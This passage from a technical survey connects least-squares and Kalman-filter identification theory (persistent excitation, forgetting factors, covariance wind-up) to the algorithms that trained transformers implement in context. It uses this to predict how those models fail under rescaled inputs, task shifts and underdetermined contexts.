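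For standard Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error in the weights is $\sigma^2 d/(k-d-1)$ when $k > d+1$. With $d = 20$, this is about $1.05\sigma^2$ for 40 examples but $20\sigma^2$ for 22. When $k$ is well below $d$, noise adds less error (about $1.1\sigma^2$ for 10 examples), although part of the signal is missing. The error of least squares on noisy data should therefore peak when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

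Song and Iannelli (2025), in *Robustness of Online Identification-Based Policy Iteration to Noisy Data*, derive an exact formula for least squares that starts from an initial guess $w_0$, with a positive-definite matrix $H_0$ that sets how much weight the guess gets. In the notation used here, it is

$$\hat w - w = (H_0 + X^\top X)^{-1}\big[H_0(w_0 - w) + X^\top\varepsilon\big]$$

Setting $w_0 = 0$ and $H_0 = \lambda I$ gives ridge regression. In a direction with eigenvalue $s$ and true weight $w_i$, its expected squared error is

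$$\frac{\lambda^2 w_i^2 + \sigma^2 s}{(s+\lambda)^2}$$

As $s$ goes to zero, this error approaches $w_i^2$, the error of estimating zero, while the least-squares error $\sigma^2/s$ grows without limit. A ridge penalty therefore protects against weak excitation but biases the estimate toward zero. Song and Iannelli also consider noise that is bounded but otherwise arbitrary. In that case, the effect of the initial guess shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but their bound on the noise term doesn't shrink with more data, because such noise could be correlated with the inputs.

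The analysis gets harder for time series, where each output, including its noise, becomes part of later inputs. With fixed inputs, least squares converges if the smallest eigenvalue grows without limit. The memorial volume *Time Series and Related Topics. In Memory of Ching-Zong Wei* explains that the condition for fixed inputs is too weak when the regressors are random. According to Hu and Ljung, in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, researchers in the 1970s generally believed otherwise, and several tried to prove it. Then Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, settled the matter with a condition that also involves the largest eigenvalue. Under mild assumptions on the noise, the squared error is at most of order

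$$\frac{\log \lambda_{\max}(X^\top X)}{\lambda_{\min}(X^\top X)}$$

so the estimate converges if the smallest eigenvalue grows faster than the logarithm of the largest. Persistent excitation guarantees this but isn't necessary, as an example from Goel and colleagues illustrates. A single input that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{i+1}$ is not persistently exciting, but its Gram matrix is the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which still grows without limit.

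Hu and Ljung extend the bound to arbitrary disturbances by adding their total squared size to the numerator. For example, if the noise includes an extra disturbance of size 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total squared size after $n$ steps is about $\sqrt n$. The smallest eigenvalue grows faster, like $n$, so least squares still converges.

Gradient methods tolerate much less imbalance between directions than least squares does. *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm* (2025) discusses a recursive method that takes one gradient step per observation. The classical guarantee for this method requires the condition number to grow no faster than the cube root of the logarithm of the total input energy, and there are counterexamples when it grows faster than the logarithm itself. For least squares, if the largest eigenvalue grows like $n$ and the smallest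 like $(\log n)^2$, the condition number grows almost as fast as $n$, but the Lai-Wei bound still goes to zero.

Someone who has identified least squares in a model of time series shouldn't predict failure just because neighboring observations are correlated. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (Even, Yüksel and Flammarion, 2024) studies systems in which each state depends on the previous $p$ states. It proves that a constrained form of least squares learns the coefficients about as fast as it would from independent data, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the influence of past states fades slowly. For stable systems, fitting too short a history still recovers the coefficients for the lags it includes.

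For a transformer with 40 examples in its context, the exact formulas are more useful than these convergence theorems, which leave the constants unspecified.

### Predicting needs less than identifying

Suppose the true weights are $w = (1, 2)$ and every context input lies along $(1, 1)$. An input $c\,(1,1)$ gives the output $3c$, so the examples determine only that $w_1 + w_2 = 3$, however many there are. Every vector $(1.5 + a,\; 1.5 - a)$ fits them perfectly, and least squares returns the smallest one, $(1.5, 1.5)$. It correctly predicts 3 for the query $(1, 1)$, but it predicts 0 for $(1, -1)$, where the true answer is $-1$.

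Any query is the sum of a part in the span of the context inputs and a part $x_\perp$ perpendicular to that span. Without noise, least squares predicts the first part's contribution to the output exactly and misses the second's, $w \cdot x_\perp$, completely. Predicting failure therefore requires knowing the query as well as the context.

The wrong answer to $(1,-1)$ doesn't help much in choosing between estimators. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero also give 0, because their estimates stay in the span of the inputs. The query $(1,1)$ separates them better. With five inputs equal to $(1,1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression predicts 2.73. One gradient step with step size $1/k$, which suits long contexts of standard Gaussian inputs, gives the weights $(3,3)$ and predicts 6.

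A transformer might also get $(1,-1)$ right. If the second weight was twice the first in every training task, $w_1 + w_2 = 3$ would be enough to work out that $w = (1,2)$.

Engineers know that an estimator can predict well without identifying the right parameters. Goel and colleagues prove that, without noise, recursive least squares' prediction error on each incoming output goes to zero even if the data are not persistently exciting. Oveissi and Goel conclude that some adaptive schemes, which inject a probing signal and reduce it as predictions improve, can therefore stop probing before the parameters are right. They instead tie the signal's strength to the estimator's remaining uncertainty, and prove that the signal can then fade to zero while the parameters still converge.

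*Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) contains a similar result for systems that depend nonlinearly on their parameters. Without an excitation condition, the estimates converge to a fixed point that is probably not the true parameter value. The accumulated excess prediction error is still bounded above, which helps to prove that the controlled system is stable.

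Such predictions remain good only as long as new data resemble the old. Goel and colleagues give the example of the system $y_t = 0.4\,y_{t-1} + 0.8\,u_{t-1}$. If the input stays at 1, the output settles at $4/3$, and the simpler rule $y_t = \tfrac43 u_{t-1}$ then also predicts it perfectly. If the input later drops to 0, the next output is 0.53, but the simpler rule predicts 0.

### Feedback and correlated noise

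Feedback control tends to produce exactly this kind of uninformative data. If a controller always sets $u_t = -F s_t$, then the system follows

$$s_{t+1} = (A - BF)\,s_t + \varepsilon_t$$

and the data depend on $A$ and $B$ only through $A - BF$. In one dimension with $F = 0.7$, a system with $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$ behaves exactly like one with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, in which the control input has no effect at all. Random noise in the state doesn't help, because the controller passes it on to the input in the same fixed proportion. Good control makes the problem worse. As Lazar (2026), in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, points out, a controller that performs well produces data with little excitation.

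A controller that keeps updating its estimates gets some information from the changes in its own behavior, but this information can arrive extremely slowly. Liu (2026), in *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain*, analyzes a classical adaptive controller that estimates a system by least squares and acts as if the estimates were correct. When the target output is zero, the ideal control law depends only on ratios of the parameters, so ideal behavior leaves their common scale undetermined. Liu proves that the controller still becomes optimal under standard assumptions. The squared error in the ratios falls roughly as $1/n$, but the squared error in the full set of parameters falls only roughly as $1/\log n$. At these rates, going from a thousand observations to a million reduces the error in the ratios a thousandfold but only halves the error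 in the full set. A constant nonzero target restores the fast rate for all the parameters.

Noise that is correlated with the regressors causes an error that never goes away. Least squares then converges to

$$w + \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x\varepsilon]$$

instead of $w$. Take a series $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + e_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$ with independent $e_t$. The term $e_{t-1}$ also affects $y_{t-1}$, so least squares converges to about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Duncan, Mandl and Pasik-Duncan (1992), in *On Least Squares Estimation in Continuous Time Linear Stochastic Systems*, derive the bias explicitly for continuous-time systems with noise that is correlated over time. Zheng (2002), in *On Least-Squares Identification of ARMAX Models*, estimates it from extra delayed outputs in order to correct for it.

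This bias can be useful for prediction. Multiplying $y_{t-1}$ by 0.71 predicts the next value with lower squared error than multiplying it by any other constant, including the true coefficient of 0.5, because 0.71 also accounts for the correlation between the noise terms. The biased estimate becomes harmful when that correlation changes, for instance if someone sets $y_{t-1}$ by hand. A transformer that does least squares should therefore fail when the correlation between inputs and noise differs between the context and the query, not merely because such a correlation exists.

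### When the weights or the state change

So far $w$ has been constant throughout the context. To see what happens when it changes, write least squares in its recursive form, with a forgetting factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of older examples:

$$P_{k+1}^{-1} = \gamma P_k^{-1} + x_k x_k^\top, \qquad \hat w_{k+1} = \hat w_k + P_{k+1}x_k\,(y_k - x_k\cdot\hat w_k)$$

The matrix $P_k$ acts as the covariance of the estimate and determines how far each new example can move the estimate. Ordinary least squares has $\gamma = 1$, so it weights all past examples equally. With persistently exciting inputs, $P_k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and the estimator adapts ever more slowly. If the weights change after 1,000 examples with isotropic inputs, the estimate gets halfway to the new weights 1,000 examples after the change and 90% of the way 9,000 examples after it. With $\gamma = 0.99$,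 the same progress takes about 69 and 230 examples.

Forgetting can cause a failure that engineers call covariance wind-up. When the inputs stop exciting some direction, the estimator keeps discarding old information about it and receives nothing new. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) notes that the inverse covariance in that direction reduces to $\gamma^k P_0^{-1}$, so the covariance grows exponentially. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps. The estimate can stay unchanged meanwhile, but when an input in the neglected direction arrives, the estimator fits that one noisy output almost exactly, as if it were the first example. In a simulation by Goel and colleagues, rounding errors eventually made the estimate diverge. Without forgetting, wind-up can't occur because the covariance never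 exceeds its starting value.

One remedy, from Goel and colleagues, is to apply forgetting only in directions where new information arrives. Lazar moves both the estimate and its covariance back toward a fixed prior at every step, which keeps the covariance between two fixed multiples of the prior covariance for any sequence of inputs. The upper limit prevents wind-up, and the lower limit keeps the estimator able to adapt. However, this method biases the estimate toward the prior.

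Recursive least squares is also a special case of the Kalman filter, with the weight vector as the hidden state. Setting $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to a state that never changes. A Kalman filter for a moving state can fail in the same way if its process noise is set too low. The calculated covariance shrinks, which shrinks the gain $L_t$, so new outputs barely correct the estimate. If the process noise is set to zero but the state follows a random walk with variance $q$ per step, the filter averages all past outputs, and its actual error variance grows as roughly $qt/3$ while its calculated variance goes to zero. Engineers call this filter divergence. Setting the process noise too high is usually less harmful, because the estimate follows the measurement noise too closely but does not drift away.

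These results also provide tests that don't depend on unusual inputs. If a transformer does ordinary least squares, changing $w$ halfway through its context should disrupt its predictions for about as long as the first half lasted. If the transformer recovers much faster, it must give less weight to old examples or detect the change in some other way.

### Rescaled inputs

Multiplying all inputs by a constant is a clean test because the context remains just as informative. Suppose a context is long, noiseless and isotropic, and every input, including the query, is multiplied by $s$, with the outputs computed from the same $w$. Least squares still recovers $w$ exactly.

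One gradient step from zero behaves quite differently. With the step size $1/k$, it is the same as the averaging rule described earlier, so it returns $s^2 w$. Its prediction for the query $s\,x$ is $s^3\, w\cdot x$, but the correct answer is $s\, w\cdot x$. Averaged over standard Gaussian $x$, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s^3 - s)^2 (w\cdot x)^2\big] = s^2(s^2-1)^2\,\|w\|^2$$

At $s = 2$ this is $36\|w\|^2$, nine times the error of always answering zero.

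More steps don't necessarily help. With a step size of $c/k$, a share $(1 - cs^2)^t$ of the weights is still missing after $t$ steps. For $c = 1/2$ and $t = 20$, the missing share is about one millionth at $s = 1$ and 7% at $s = 1/2$. At $s = 2$ the estimate alternates between zero and twice the true weights, and at larger $s$ it diverges. Many-step gradient descent therefore fails abruptly at a scale one can calculate in advance.

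Newton iteration is even more sensitive if its starting guess $M_0 = \alpha X^\top X$ uses a fixed $\alpha$. It converges only when $\alpha$ times the square of the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ is below 2, and this product grows as $s^4$. A starting guess that leaves 90% of the error at $s = 1$ no longer converges once $s$ exceeds about 2.1. So to predict how a network that approximates a second-order method will behave on larger inputs, we also need to know whether it adjusts the starting guess to the context.

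### The predictions side by side

The table below assumes that each estimator keeps its settings from training: the ridge penalty, the step size, the number of steps, and the Kalman filter's matrices and noise covariances. One gradient step uses step size $1/k$. The filter has no regression inputs, so its entries for input shifts refer to known control inputs, or to a part of the state that can't be inferred from the outputs. The regression entries assume noiseless data, except in the row on noise.

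All five estimators are linear in the outputs, so rescaling the outputs can't distinguish them. But if a transformer's predictions don't scale in proportion, it isn't implementing any of the five exactly. Rescaling the inputs distinguishes the estimators best.

| Change at test time | Least squares | Ridge regression | One gradient step | Many gradient steps | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
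| Too few examples | Misses $w\cdot x_\perp$; average relative error $1-k/d$ | Same, plus some shrinkage | Relative error about $(d+1)/k$ | Same as least squares if it converges | Larger error until the effect of the initial state estimate fades |
| Collinear inputs | Right within the span, misses $w\cdot x_\perp$ outside it | Same, plus some shrinkage within the span | Wrong scale within the span, zero outside it | Same as least squares, unless the largest eigenvalue makes it diverge | No correction for state directions that the outputs don't reveal; output forecasts unaffected |
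| Inputs rescaled by $s$ | No change in relative error | Acts as if the penalty were $\lambda/s^2$ | Relative error $(s^2-1)^2$ in long contexts | Too slow for small $s$, divergence for large $s$ | No change if the filter includes the inputs' known effect |
| Outputs rescaled, with any noise in proportion | Predictions scale in proportion | Predictions scale in proportion | Predictions scale in proportion | Predictions scale in proportion | Forecasts scale in proportion |
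| New input subspace | No loss if the context spans the query | Little loss if the context excites the query's direction well | No extra loss if the variance per direction is as in training | No loss if the eigenvalues are similar to those in training | No loss if the system is the same |
| More noise in the outputs | Weight error rises with $\sigma^2\sum_i 1/s_i$ | Smaller rise, but the penalty is now too low | Weight error rises by about $\sigma^2 d/k$ | Like least squares, with less noise in weak directions | Gain too high, so forecasts follow the noise |
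| Task shift | No loss on any linear task | Bias grows with the size of the weights | Error grows in proportion to $\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Same, but tiny if the steps converge | Wrong forecasts, because $A$ and $C$ are out of date |

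## Models whose algorithm is known exactly

Every forecast in that table depends on settings such as the step size or the penalty, which researchers must estimate from the network's behavior for most trained networks. Networks with a single layer of linear attention are an exception, and their failures should be the easiest to predict from an identified algorithm. Theorists have derived the weights that training gives these networks, so we can write down their predictions for any context, including contexts unlike those in training.

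### One gradient step with the training covariance built in

The layer receives the context and the query as the columns of a matrix:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_k & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_k & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer multiplies the columns with one another and writes its prediction in the bottom right corner, replacing the zero. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives hand-built weights with which such a layer takes one gradient step on the context loss, but this construction alone does not show which weights training would produce.

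Suppose the layer multiplies the gradient step by some matrix $A$, known as a preconditioner. With $S = X^\top X/k$ and noiseless outputs, its prediction is

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A\,\tfrac1k X^\top y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A S w$$

and training has to choose $A$. Let the training contexts hold $N$ examples with Gaussian inputs of covariance $\Lambda$, and let $w$ be standard Gaussian. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives $A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \mathbb{E}[S]$. For Gaussian inputs $\mathbb{E}[S] = \Lambda$ and $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \Lambda\Gamma$, so the best choice is $A = \Gamma^{-1}$, where

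$$\Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove that no other setting of the layer's weights does better. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow converges to these optimal weights from a suitable class of random starting weights, even though the loss is non-convex. Gradient flow is an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps and, in this case, unlimited data.

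For long training contexts, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, so the preconditioner divides each direction by its variance in training. One step can therefore replace the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula, provided that the inputs in the context vary as they did in training. The trace term acts like a ridge penalty and compensates for the random scatter of $S$ in short contexts.

This penalty remains however long the test context is. With $d = 20$, isotropic inputs and training contexts of 40 examples, $\Gamma = 1.525\,I$, so the average prediction is about a third too small. When the test context also has 40 examples, the error is 34% of the error from always answering zero. With an unlimited test context, it is still 12%. This limit follows directly from the weights, but someone who knew only that the network "does gradient descent" wouldn't have predicted it.

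### What the formula tolerates

For a long test context whose inputs have covariance $\Lambda'$, the prediction approaches

$$\hat y \to x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\Lambda'\, w$$

The prediction is therefore right when $\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda'$ is close to the identity, and most of the network's behavior under shift follows from this.

If only the tasks change, then $\Lambda' = \Lambda$. With long training contexts the two matrices cancel, and the prediction is right for every $w$, however large. Zhang and colleagues extend this to outputs that aren't a linear function of the inputs. In that case the network approaches the best linear predictor. Noise that is independent of the inputs averages out.

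The tolerance is incomplete when training contexts are shorter. Suppose the input variances in 20 dimensions add up to 20, one direction has variance 0.1, and $N = 40$. Even with an unlimited test context, the network then recovers only 17% of a weight along that direction. This adds little to the training error because the direction contributes little to the outputs. But on a test task whose weights lie entirely along that direction, the network's error is 70% of the error from always predicting zero.

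Changes in the query are also harmless if the context is long and its inputs have the training covariance. If the query is perpendicular to every context input, a network trained on isotropic inputs predicts zero, as least squares does. A network trained on inputs with unequal variances generally predicts a nonzero value, because its preconditioner moves the weight estimate out of the span of the context inputs. Such a query is therefore a simple way to distinguish this network's algorithm from least squares.

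The network fails when the input covariance changes. On inputs rescaled by $s$, its prediction is off by a factor of $s^2$, as is the prediction of one plain gradient step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the deeper transformers of Garg and colleagues also failed on rescaled inputs, and infer that those networks don't run least squares either.

This can happen even if the total variance of the inputs stays the same. If a network is trained with long contexts on two inputs with variances 4 and 1, then tested on inputs with variances 1 and 4, it estimates the first weight at a quarter of its true value and the second at four times its true value. For standard Gaussian weights, the expected squared error is 36.6, about seven times the error of always predicting zero, while least squares would make no error.

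One possible repair is to adjust the attention temperature, which divides all the attention scores. In linear attention, this multiplies every prediction by the same constant. A constant of $1/s^2$ undoes a rescaling by $s$. For the swapped variances, the best constant is about 0.25, which reduces the average error from 36.6 to 0.88, compared with 5 for always answering zero. However, the estimate of the first weight is then only 6% of its true value, because a single constant can correct the overall scale of the inputs but not a change in their relative variances.

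### Why varied training inputs don't fix it

The obvious remedy is to train on many different input covariances. Zhang and colleagues analyze this too. They draw a new diagonal covariance for every training sequence, with independent variances $\lambda$ for the different inputs, and prove that gradient flow again finds the best weights. With long contexts, the preconditioner for each input becomes the constant

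$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}$$

If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, then $a = 2/6 = 1/3$. The network recovers a fraction $\lambda/3$ of each weight, so it is right only for inputs whose variance is 3. Its average prediction is a third of the correct value. Even on new sequences from the training distribution, its expected squared error is a third of the error from always predicting zero.

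The cause is therefore the limited capacity of a single linear attention layer, not a lack of training coverage. Least squares computes a new inverse for each context, while the layer can only store one fixed substitute. When the covariance varies, training produces a compromise that favors high-variance inputs, because errors on them add more to the loss.

### Tolerance of new tasks depends on the old ones

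The analysis so far assumed that training tasks vary equally in every direction. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead draw the training weights from an $r$-dimensional subspace and test on weights from a subspace rotated from it by an angle $\theta$. They keep the inputs isotropic.

The earlier derivation carries over. If the training tasks have covariance $C$ and there is no noise, the best preconditioner is

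$$A = C\Big[\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)C + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{N}I\Big]^{-1}$$

$A$ is zero in directions where the training tasks never varied, so the network ignores that part of any new task. For long contexts, it recovers only the projection of the true weights onto the training subspace. The relative squared error is $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true weights and that subspace, so it is 25% at 30 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees.

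The result changes if half the training tasks come from one subspace and half from a perpendicular one. Kwon and colleagues prove that the trained layer then handles tasks at every angle between the two, even though such tasks have zero probability in training. For $r = 5$ without noise, their bound guarantees less than a tenth of the error from always answering zero, provided the training and test contexts have at least 100 examples.

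This generalization is unsurprising for linear attention because the formula depends on the training tasks only through their covariance $C$. Two perpendicular subspaces therefore have the same effect as a single Gaussian that covers both, and the layer can't represent that the mixtures were missing from its training data.

A deeper softmax network could in principle represent that fact, so its behavior is more informative. Kwon and colleagues trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture on multiples of $\cos(\pi x)$, and its error rose as the test functions moved away from this family. When they trained it on multiples of $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$ and $\cos(3\pi x)$, with each sequence using only one of the three, it also learned their combinations. An exact Bayesian predictor with that training prior would give these combinations zero probability, so the simple formula describes the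 deep network better here than the Bayesian account does.

### Time series: every new task changes the inputs

In regression, the experimenter chooses the inputs and the task independently, but in a dynamical system, the matrix that the network has to learn also generates its inputs. A task shift therefore usually shifts the inputs too, and the tolerance of new tasks that Zhang and colleagues proved for regression doesn't carry over.

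*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies the noiseless system $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$. Each $W$ is diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value 1, so every coordinate rotates in the complex plane without changing magnitude. The network receives each state paired with the one before it. The paper proves that gradient flow converges to a network that performs one gradient step on the least-squares problem of fitting $W$. The proof assumes that some of the weight matrices start out diagonal and that the initial states satisfy a symmetry condition, which holds if their coordinates are independent with mean zero and finite moments.

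Whether one step is enough depends on the starting point $x_1$. After long training sequences, the step size approaches $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^6]$, where $x$ is a coordinate of $x_1$. The network recovers the process if and only if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}\Big(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} x_t x_t^{*}\Big)x_T \;\to\; x_T$$

for every starting point and every $W$ as the test length $T$ grows ($x_t^*$ is the conjugate transpose). Because each coordinate keeps its initial size, the average in brackets approaches a diagonal matrix of the squared starting values. The condition thus requires every nonzero coordinate to start at the same fixed size.

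Gaussian starting points violate this. For variance $\sigma^2$, the step size is $3\sigma^4/(15\sigma^6) = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. If a coordinate starts $z$ standard deviations from zero, the network's prediction is $z^2/5$ times the correct one, so it is right only if $|z| \approx 2.24$. The average ratio is $1/5$, and the expected squared error is 40% of the error from always predicting zero. As with varying covariances, the network fails because it uses one fixed step size for all sequences, although each has its own Gram matrix.

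Zheng and colleagues checked these results by training on 10,000 sequences of length 100 in five dimensions. When the sequences started at Gaussian points, the network's predictions settled at a fifth of the true values. The network recovered the process when each starting point had a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size. Initializing the network with ordinary Gaussian weights changed the final weights somewhat but not the test results, so the forecast doesn't seem to depend on the convenient initialization used in the proof.

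The algorithm depends on the training data. When every sequence started from the same vector of ones, the trained network provably didn't perform a plain gradient step. Its weight matrices became dense, and Zheng and colleagues interpret the result as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent.

### Noise, hidden states and depth

Adding noise doesn't help. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers $x_t = Wx_{t-1} + \xi_t$, where the eigenvalues of $W$ lie between 0 and 1 and the network observes the state directly. In one dimension, a system with coefficient $w$ settles at a variance of $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$. If $\sigma = 1$, this is 1.33 for $w = 0.5$ and 5.26 for $w = 0.9$. A gradient step sized for the first system therefore gives a prediction about four times too large for the second.

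Cole and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of a single layer of linear attention over the range of systems stays above a positive constant, however long the sequence. The proof covers one-dimensional systems and fixes some of the layer's parameters, but they expect the result to hold more generally.

The error can vanish with more layers. In one construction, the network's depth grows with $\log T$ and its error is at most of order $\log(T)/T$. Its layers run Richardson iteration, a simple method for solving linear equations, using a covariance computed from the context instead of the stored one. This is only an existence result, and nobody has established whether a fixed number of layers would be enough.

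The setting closest to the Kalman filter has hidden states as well as noise. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, let the network see only a noisy scalar output $y_t$ and predict the next one from a window of past outputs. For a window of one, they prove that the best single layer predicts

$$\hat y_T = \eta\, y_{T-1}\cdot\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=1}^{T-2} y_i\,y_{i+1}$$

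with a fixed $\eta$. This is one gradient step on the problem of predicting each output from the previous one. The theorem concerns the best weights rather than the path of training, and it needs a distribution of systems in which $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely. In their experiments, the trained weights had the predicted form.

Since the outputs also serve as inputs here, the formula is cubic in them. Doubling all the outputs, for instance by changing the unit of measurement, makes the prediction eight times as large. Least squares and a suitably adjusted Kalman filter would only double their forecasts, so changing the units is a very easy way to test for this algorithm.

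The evidence for wider windows is numerical. Vladarean and colleagues prove that a checkerboard pattern of zeros in the weights is consistent with the conditions for an optimum, and their trained networks show this pattern. They observe that the resulting computation resembles two steps of preconditioned conjugate gradients, a faster method related to gradient descent that uses previous directions to choose each new one. For windows of four outputs, the key direction in the network's formula had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the corresponding conjugate-gradient direction in one family of systems and 0.93 in another.

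Those figures don't yet support much of a forecast. Vladarean and colleagues computed them from gradients and curvatures averaged over many sequences, so they don't show agreement on individual contexts, and cosine similarity ignores size. The network's formula also contains a correction term that the standard method lacks. Unfortunately, wide windows are the interesting case, since one past output usually gives little information about a hidden state with several dimensions. The match that Balim and colleagues found between a full transformer and the Kalman filter still has no proven explanation.

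### From one layer to deep softmax models

The theorems are weaker for deeper linear networks. Ahn and colleagues study networks in which each layer takes one preconditioned gradient step. For two layers with isotropic inputs and symmetric weights, they prove that the best network uses a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they show only that weights with preconditioners proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$ come arbitrarily close to critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A critical point may not minimize the loss, and the loss can have several critical points.

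Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs with variances between 0.0625 and 1, and the preconditioners converged to multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$ while the loss fell almost to zero. If we accept that description, the behavior under shift follows. Let $r$ be the ratio of test variance to training variance in some direction, and let layer $\ell$ have step size $a_\ell$. After $L$ layers, the share of the weight still missing is

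$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}(1 - a_\ell r)$$

With equal step sizes, this is the earlier formula for repeated gradient steps on rescaled inputs, so extra layers make the network more accurate near its training distribution and less accurate far from it.

Giving each layer its own step size can cause errors even at input variances between those seen in training. Suppose the training contexts are isotropic with variance either 1 or 10. Two layers with step sizes 1 and $1/10$ leave no error at either variance. At a variance of 5, however, the share of the true weight still missing after both layers is $(1-5)(1-0.5) = -2$, so the estimate is three times the true weight.

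A looped network applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has only one step size. With a step size of $2/11$, two loops leave 67% of the weight missing at both training variances and less everywhere in between, and 20 loops leave at most 2%. Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that ordinary deep linear-attention networks can fail under shifts that are exponentially small in their depth, whereas looped ones are about as expressive and stay robust under mild assumptions. Whether a deep network's layers share weights therefore matters for predicting its failures, even if both kinds of network run "multi-step gradient descent".

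Softmax changes the failures differently. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyze one layer of softmax attention whose inputs always come from a fixed set of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors. The trained layer works like a lookup table. It puts most of its attention on context examples whose input equals the query and averages their outputs.

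The layer's exact error can be derived for the case where new vectors replace the training set. If the new vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, attention spreads evenly over the context and the layer predicts the average output. For $K = 4$, its error is then 75% of the error from always answering zero, even though the context contains the right answer. The layer can fail the same way on a new vector within the span of the training vectors, if the query points along their average.

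This layer responds to rescaled inputs quite differently from linear attention. Multiplying the inputs by $s$ multiplies the attention scores by $s^2$, so the lookup becomes sharper and more accurate as the inputs grow, and blurrier as they shrink. If the layer gives 95% of its attention to the correct vector out of four, halving the inputs reduces this to 48% and raises the relative error from 0.3% to 36%. Someone who knows only that a model has one attention layer trained on linear tasks therefore can't even predict whether larger or smaller inputs will make it less accurate.

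Full transformers are more robust than the linear formula. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression with isotropic inputs, then tested them on random covariances with exponentially distributed variances, multiplied by 1, 4 or 9. For a single linear layer with the same training and long contexts, the formula gives errors at these scales that are 3, 81 and 451 times the error of always answering zero. The GPT-2 models succeeded at the smallest scale and failed at the other two. Training on random covariances improved their results on high-variance inputs, but they still didn't match least squares at the largest scale.

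The formula correctly predicted that large inputs can make the models fail, but it gave the wrong threshold for when this starts. It also wrongly predicted that varied training can't help, when in fact it helped the deep models.

In the same experiments, the error of the GPT-2 models spiked when the test context was longer than the training contexts, although more examples should only help. No estimator in the earlier table fails this way. Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings, the learned vectors that mark each item's place in the sequence. Training never updates the vectors for places beyond the training length, so they keep their random starting values. The linear network has no positional encodings, so its formula could not have predicted the spike.

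## Contexts that do not determine the answer

Without persistent excitation, several sets of parameters fit the context equally well, so every method must fail on some queries. Researchers can still test a theoretical prediction of what a well-trained model should answer in these cases. Nobody has derived a formula for a deep transformer's errors, so researchers have to measure them and compare them with the theoretical errors of the estimator.

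### Fewer examples than dimensions

For contexts of $k < 20$ examples, the error of Garg and colleagues' transformer closely followed the least-squares value of $1 - k/20$. They also tested queries perpendicular to every context input, for which the context gives no information about the answer. Least squares predicts zero for such a query, which gives an error of 1. The transformer's error was also close to 1, as was that of a much smaller network with 0.2 million parameters.

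An error of 1 means that the networks predicted something close to zero, since arbitrary guesses would have pushed the error above 1. The training loss explains why. Let $m$ be the average of all weight vectors that fit the context, weighted by how often they occur in training, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance. A prediction $\hat y$ for the query $x$ then has the expected squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - w\cdot x)^2 \,\big|\, \text{context}\big] = x^\top \Sigma\, x + (\hat y - m\cdot x)^2$$

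The first term is the error caused by the missing information, and no network can reduce it. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses the same covariance to express the error of the optimal predictor. The second term is zero only if the network predicts $m\cdot x$. A network that picked one plausible weight vector at random would double the error, which would be 2 on the perpendicular queries. Training therefore favors a fixed answer, set by the training prior, over a random one.

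For Garg and colleagues' network, this answer is the same as that of least squares. The training weights are Gaussian with mean zero, so the average of the weight vectors that fit the context is also the smallest of them. We therefore can't tell from agreement on short contexts whether the network runs least squares or relies on its prior. If the training weights had a nonzero mean $\mu$, the best prediction for a query perpendicular to the context inputs would be $\mu\cdot x$, while least squares would still predict zero.

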